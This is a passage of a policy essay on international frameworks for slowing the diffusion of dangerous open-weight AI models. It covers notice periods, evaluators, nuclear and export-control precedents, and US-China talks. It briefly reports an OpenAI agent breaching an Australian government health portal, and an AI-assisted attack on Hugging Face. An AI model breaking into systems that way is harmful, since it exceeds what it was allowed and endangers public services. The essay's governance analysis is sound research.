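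Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast about the AI industry, that nobody can measure the frontier. That is a serious problem for an agreement to slow AI progress in general, because there is no agreed way to measure it. It matters less for controlling diffusion, where testers only have to find out whether a given model can do a specific dangerous thing.

The framework would have to use simpler measures, such as training compute or a high score on an ordinary programming benchmark, to select which models get the full hacking test. A small company that distilled a very good programming assistant would then have to take the test, even though its training compute was low. A company with a large but mediocre model might have to take the test once and have no further duties after that.

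### How much notice?

For software, the notice period should be as long as repairs take. If a developer gives notice and hands over the flaws its model has found at the same time, 59 days would be enough to write and install the repairs in the fast case described earlier. Z.ai allowed only two weeks before it released GLM-5.3.

The notice should include the results of tests on a version that experts have fine-tuned for misuse. It should also include a hash of the weights, so that the developer can't test one version and release another. No practical notice period is long enough for a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, so members would need the power to forbid its release.

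### Incidents and evaluators

An incident report needs enough detail for another company to look for the same fault in its own systems. It should include the model, the safeguards in use and how long the problem went unnoticed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive asks every frontier developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own failure. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Other developers can follow his advice only if they learn what went wrong.

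Amodei also proposes embedded evaluators, outside specialists with ongoing access to a company much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while invited evaluators have only the access the company grants. METR and Redwood, for example, accepted strict limits when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

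The *ModelTalk* discussion also raises the problem of relying so heavily on METR. If one organisation inspects every leading developer, a mistake or conflict of interest there affects the whole system. One suggestion is a kind of jury duty for AI researchers. Evaluators could also be paid from a common fund instead of by the company they inspect, and companies could lose the right to choose them.

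### Making membership worth the cost

If a two-month wait costs an open-weight developer $30 million in lost business, the developer will join only if membership is worth more than that. Members could offer free testing, early warnings about flaws, and access to stronger closed models for defensive work. Governments could also make chip licences easier to get.

A developer that joins may still be tempted to cheat. If it publishes weights without notice, everyone can see the breach, so a penalty somewhat above $30 million would make the breach unprofitable. A developer that hides a bad test result is much harder to catch. If evaluators would discover and prove the concealment only one time in four, the penalty would have to exceed $120 million. Withdrawing the benefits of membership would be quicker than collecting a fine abroad, but it works only if those benefits are large.

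### Precedents

#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and nearly every country has joined it. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they can get nuclear technology for peaceful uses. The five states that had nuclear weapons when the treaty was written promised to negotiate disarmament.

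The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives latecomers a reason to join, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common measure for checking compliance. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and tries to detect the loss of that much. If a plant's records show 500 kilograms and its stores hold 492, the plant has to explain the difference. Counting wouldn't detect the theft of AI model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. AI chips are easier to track because they are physical objects that few companies can make, but someone who already has the weights needs only a few chips to run the model.

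Trading access for inspection also works differently with software, because a developer can't take back weights it has shared the way a supplier of reactor fuel can stop deliveries. An AI version of the treaty would therefore have to offer access through a hosted service, which the host can cut off. States that watched Washington shut off Claude Fable 5 in June may not value such access much.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty remained useful because a state outside it still had to build its own weapons, and one that succeeded didn't automatically give everyone else a bomb. A single AI developer that publishes a model's weights, however, can make that model available to the whole world.

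#### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies whose export they will control. They tell one another about some of the exports they refuse, but each government decides for itself what to license. This makes membership easy to accept, even for rivals such as the United States and Russia, though China hasn't joined. It also means a buyer refused by one member can try another.

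Members change the lists by consensus, which can be slow. In 2013 they added tools related to hacking software, and security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from reporting flaws across borders. Members took until 2017 to agree on clearer exemptions, and a frontier capability can spread several times over in four years.

The lists also generally exempt software that is already in the public domain. If members applied the same principle to AI, a developer could need a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign laboratory but not to publish them for everyone. The exemption is sensible for ordinary software, but for a dangerous open-weight model it would favour publication, which nobody can undo.

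#### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Rival companies already cooperate on security flaws with little help from the law. In June 2017 Google researchers privately told Intel, AMD and Arm about serious flaws in their processors, later called Meltdown and Spectre. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon worked on repairs for about seven months before the flaws became public in January 2018. The news came out a few days earlier than planned, partly because outsiders had noticed unexplained changes to Linux.

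This system works because the person who finds a flaw normally sets a deadline and publishes the details when it passes. The software maker has a reason to hurry because ignoring the warning would lead to embarrassment and angry customers. Most of the companies also expect to need the same advance warning from their rivals later.

Threatening to publish a dangerous model's weights would make no sense, because publication is what defenders want to prevent. Evaluators could instead threaten to publish a developer's failed test results, which would put some pressure on a company that cares about its reputation. Dangerous models also differ from flawed software in that an update can repair the software but can't remove a capability from downloaded weights. The deadlines and private warnings are still worth copying, especially before a release.

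### Current proposals

| Proposal | Measurement and checks | How it would affect rivals abroad | Why companies would comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Outside testing and embedded evaluators | Coordination with China, alongside limits on chips, theft and distillation | Voluntary promises now, law later |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | Evaluations for severe risks, comparable reports and outside audits | Mainly by setting an American example | A condition on government purchases, among other duties |
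| Christiano | Transparency and shared safety standards | International coordination | Governance strong enough to slow development when necessary |
| Manhattan Institute | Independent risk evaluations before open-weight releases | American open-weight models would compete with Chinese ones | Protection from antitrust law |

#### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei's September 2026 plan has three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In June he had called for compulsory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

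Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), adds principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents these principles as a minimum. Mowshowitz still considers Anthropic's standards for itself badly inadequate.

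Pacing could shorten the head start if only the leaders slow down. Suppose open-weight developers are six months behind and keep their current speed while the leaders halve theirs. The followers would gain half a month every month and catch up after a year. In practice they would probably slow down too, because they would have fewer new ideas and model outputs to copy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to prevent China from catching up by restricting chips and chipmaking equipment and by acting against theft and unauthorised distillation. Those restrictions make the plan safer for American companies but give Chinese developers less reason to join it.

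#### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's proposals for democratic governance include a blueprint for an American federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy group, mainly criticizes the blueprint for listing duties without saying which must come first. The order matters in any shared framework. Developers need a common measure before they can write comparable reports, auditors need a standard to check against, and a government that buys only from companies that pass an audit needs the audits to be reliable. The purchasing condition also has little effect on a foreign developer that gives its model weights away and sells nothing to the US government.

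#### Christiano's lecture

Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and was head of safety at CAISI until this year, worries mainly that people will lose control of AI systems. He argues in the Hinton Lectures that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters most. His third lecture covers transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. All three would also help with diffusion, but a slowdown agreed for his reasons might end once the leading developers could control their own models, when defenders might still need more time to prepare for other people's copies of them.

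*Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, suggests how an agreement to slow down could be linked to tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails a test should pause some of its work, and other developers should pause related work until they have suitable precautions. This treats a dangerous capability in one model as a warning that rivals may soon build it too, which fits the evidence on how quickly they catch up.

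#### The Manhattan Institute's trade

American laboratories want legal protection to cooperate against security threats without being accused of forming a cartel. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting that protection if the laboratories promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

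The American think tank wants these models to replace Chinese ones, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. It also argues that defenders need good open-weight models. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests for help, so it analysed the attack with GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

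A schedule would give software maintainers advance notice of each release, and the risk of losing legal protection would give laboratories a reason to follow the rules. But Chinese developers don't need American antitrust protection, so the trade offers them nothing. The trade could also increase the number of capable open-weight models. The think tank accepts that the range of acceptable capability is narrow, because a model has to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish. For hacking, there may be no acceptable level unless developers can remove dangerous skills without spoiling the model for programmers.

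### What exists between states

On 24 September 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are nearly identical, though Washington calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and Beijing calls it AI. Neither announcement makes the channel operational. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had given no starting date and hadn't defined which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

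The choice of trigger determines which incidents get reported. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests reporting cases in which an AI agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but Chan's probably wouldn't, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. A narrow trigger avoids false alarms, but it also leaves out near misses that could help other companies prevent something worse.

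Triolo points out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring this, and California's law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. Washington could therefore have a direct line to Beijing and still learn of an incident too late to warn it. The US–China channel also leaves out other countries, such as Australia, which said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health portals.

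#### The November meetings

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a useful first step towards a common measure, but it falls well short of sharing test results or letting one side's evaluators examine the other's models.

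Trump and Xi had a friendly hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it doesn't affect who can download a model.

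At the Pacific leaders' summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety. As of early December, neither government appears to have said that the incident channel is operating or published results from any exchange on testing. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results in September may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

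#### Joint testing

Governments that trust one another have gone further. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, launched a network of government AI institutes. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. A framework that attaches duties to a test score depends on getting such details right.

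China isn't a member of the network, but in July 2026 the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for hacking skills. Once an open-weight model is released, an institute can test it without the developer's permission. This makes open-weight models easier to check than closed ones, although the check may come after harm has begun.

The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants national institutes to develop verification techniques together. These steps mainly concern AI systems that automate AI research, but the same institutes could agree on tests for hacking and biology. The technical work could begin even if their governments never sign a treaty.

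### Objections

#### Nobody can verify a secret model

A company or state could sign an agreement and still hide a stronger model. In Liron Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, the AI analyst Jeremie Harris says the technology needed to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence doesn't exist yet. He also thinks a treaty is unlikely because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to seek an agreement directly after an AI disaster, and wants the tools to enforce it ready by then.

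Large secret training runs are easier to notice than small ones. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three months needs about 32,000 H100 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would use about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Satellite pictures, power use and chip purchases could reveal a data centre of that size, though not what it was doing. Fine-tuning can take two chips and less than a day, which is too small to detect by satellite.

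*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reviews methods that one country can use alone and methods that need the other's help. A framework for diffusion can rely on the first kind more than a general slowdown can, because an open-weight release is public. Evaluators can tell whether a laboratory published a model without notice, even if they can't be sure it has no secret model. Secrecy is a much bigger problem for stolen weights and for models that a state keeps for its own use.

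*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That design seems right, but each side would still have to trust the evidence that the other had used its brakes, so verification remains the hardest part.

#### One absentee can release to everyone

A framework helps even if some developers don't join. Suppose ten developers could publish a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of doing so in the next six months. If their decisions are independent, there is a 35% chance that none will. If eight join and follow a rule against publishing it, that chance rises to 81%.

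Developers' decisions affect one another. When most developers hold back a release, the others may find it more profitable to go ahead, so the benefit of holding back is probably smaller than it would be if each developer decided independently. Members should expect a release eventually and use the delay to repair software.

China's position matters most because its developers make most of the leading open-weight models. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says that Beijing takes AI risks seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. Open-weight models have also become part of China's foreign policy. The podcast suggests that a major security incident could change Beijing's view of open releases, but that, judging by its response to COVID-19, Beijing would probably restrict access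 instead of sharing what happened. That would slow diffusion without giving other countries the incident reports they need.

#### Transparency can teach attackers

A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. Members could limit this risk by giving each group only the information it needs. A software maintainer needs to know the exact flaw, an evaluator needs the test results, and the public may only need to know that a model passed a danger threshold. Members could publish more after users had installed the fixes.

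Sending reports of software flaws to governments is risky because their intelligence agencies use such flaws. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and American agencies keep some flaws secret for their own operations. Neither country would want its rival to see its unrepaired flaws. Flaw reports should therefore go directly to whoever can repair the software, while governments send each other general warnings.

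Even a short public warning tells rivals that a capability is possible, but defenders can't prepare for something they haven't heard of. It makes sense to delay the details of a flaw in one program. But rivals are likely to find out about a new general capability within months anyway, so an early warning probably helps defenders more than rivals.

#### Incumbents may write the rules for themselves

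Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself. Alberto's essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. The newspaper has its own political interests, but a slowdown could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead.

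Competition law provides some protection against rivals agreeing to delay better products, since such an agreement would usually look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants would need government support. Any exemption from competition law should be narrow. For example, companies could share dangerous test results and incident reports, but not prices, customer lists or plans for harmless products.

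Compliance costs can also favour large companies. A rule that requires a hundred-page report and a team of lawyers is much easier for Anthropic to follow than for a start-up. Members could reduce this advantage by paying for the tests and giving open-weight developers, security researchers and smaller countries seats on the body that sets the thresholds. The strictest duties would then usually fall on the leading companies, because they tend to reach each danger level first. But a threshold set just above the leaders' current models would apply to no one until a newcomer passed it, so the people who set it should not work for the companies it affects.

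### An outsider close to the threshold

Suppose the members set their hacking threshold at an average of 28 steps in AISI's 32-step network attack. A developer outside the framework publishes its models' weights, and its last three models, released four months apart, averaged 12, 18 and 24 steps. If this trend continues, its models will reach 28 steps about 80 days after the latest release. The later steps are harder, so it might take longer, but the next model could also jump well past the threshold.

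The members can start by testing the model whose weights are already public. They should remove its refusals, give it better tools and measure how many steps it completes. It may already average 28 steps with this help, which would mean it has reached the threshold. If it hasn't, the members can record its attacks on a test network and give the recordings to security companies, who can teach their software to recognise similar attacks.

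Meanwhile, members with stronger closed models can give them to the owners of the software most at risk. In the fast case, repairs take 68 days, which fits within the 80 days before the release. In the slow case, they take 221 days and users would be exposed for about 141 days after the release, so members should spend their money on the slow cases.

They can also approach the developer. It may not want to join, but it might agree to delay release by a month in exchange for free testing and a list of the flaws its model is likely to find. With 110 days instead of 80, defenders could finish repairs that take somewhat longer than in the fast case. The developer's government has reason to encourage this deal because its own hospitals and banks run much of the same software. If the developer is Chinese, American officials can raise the matter in the new dialogue, though the dialogue gives them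 no power to compel agreement.

If the developer publishes anyway, members' hosting companies could still refuse to run the model for people who try to attack networks, though some criminals would move to a host outside the framework. Members' governments could also refuse the developer new chip licences. This wouldn't recall the model, but it would give the developer a stronger reason to give notice before its next release.

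If the threshold concerned viruses instead of networks, 80 days would be too short for most defences. Before training began, the members would have to persuade the developer to filter the dangerous biology out of its training data.
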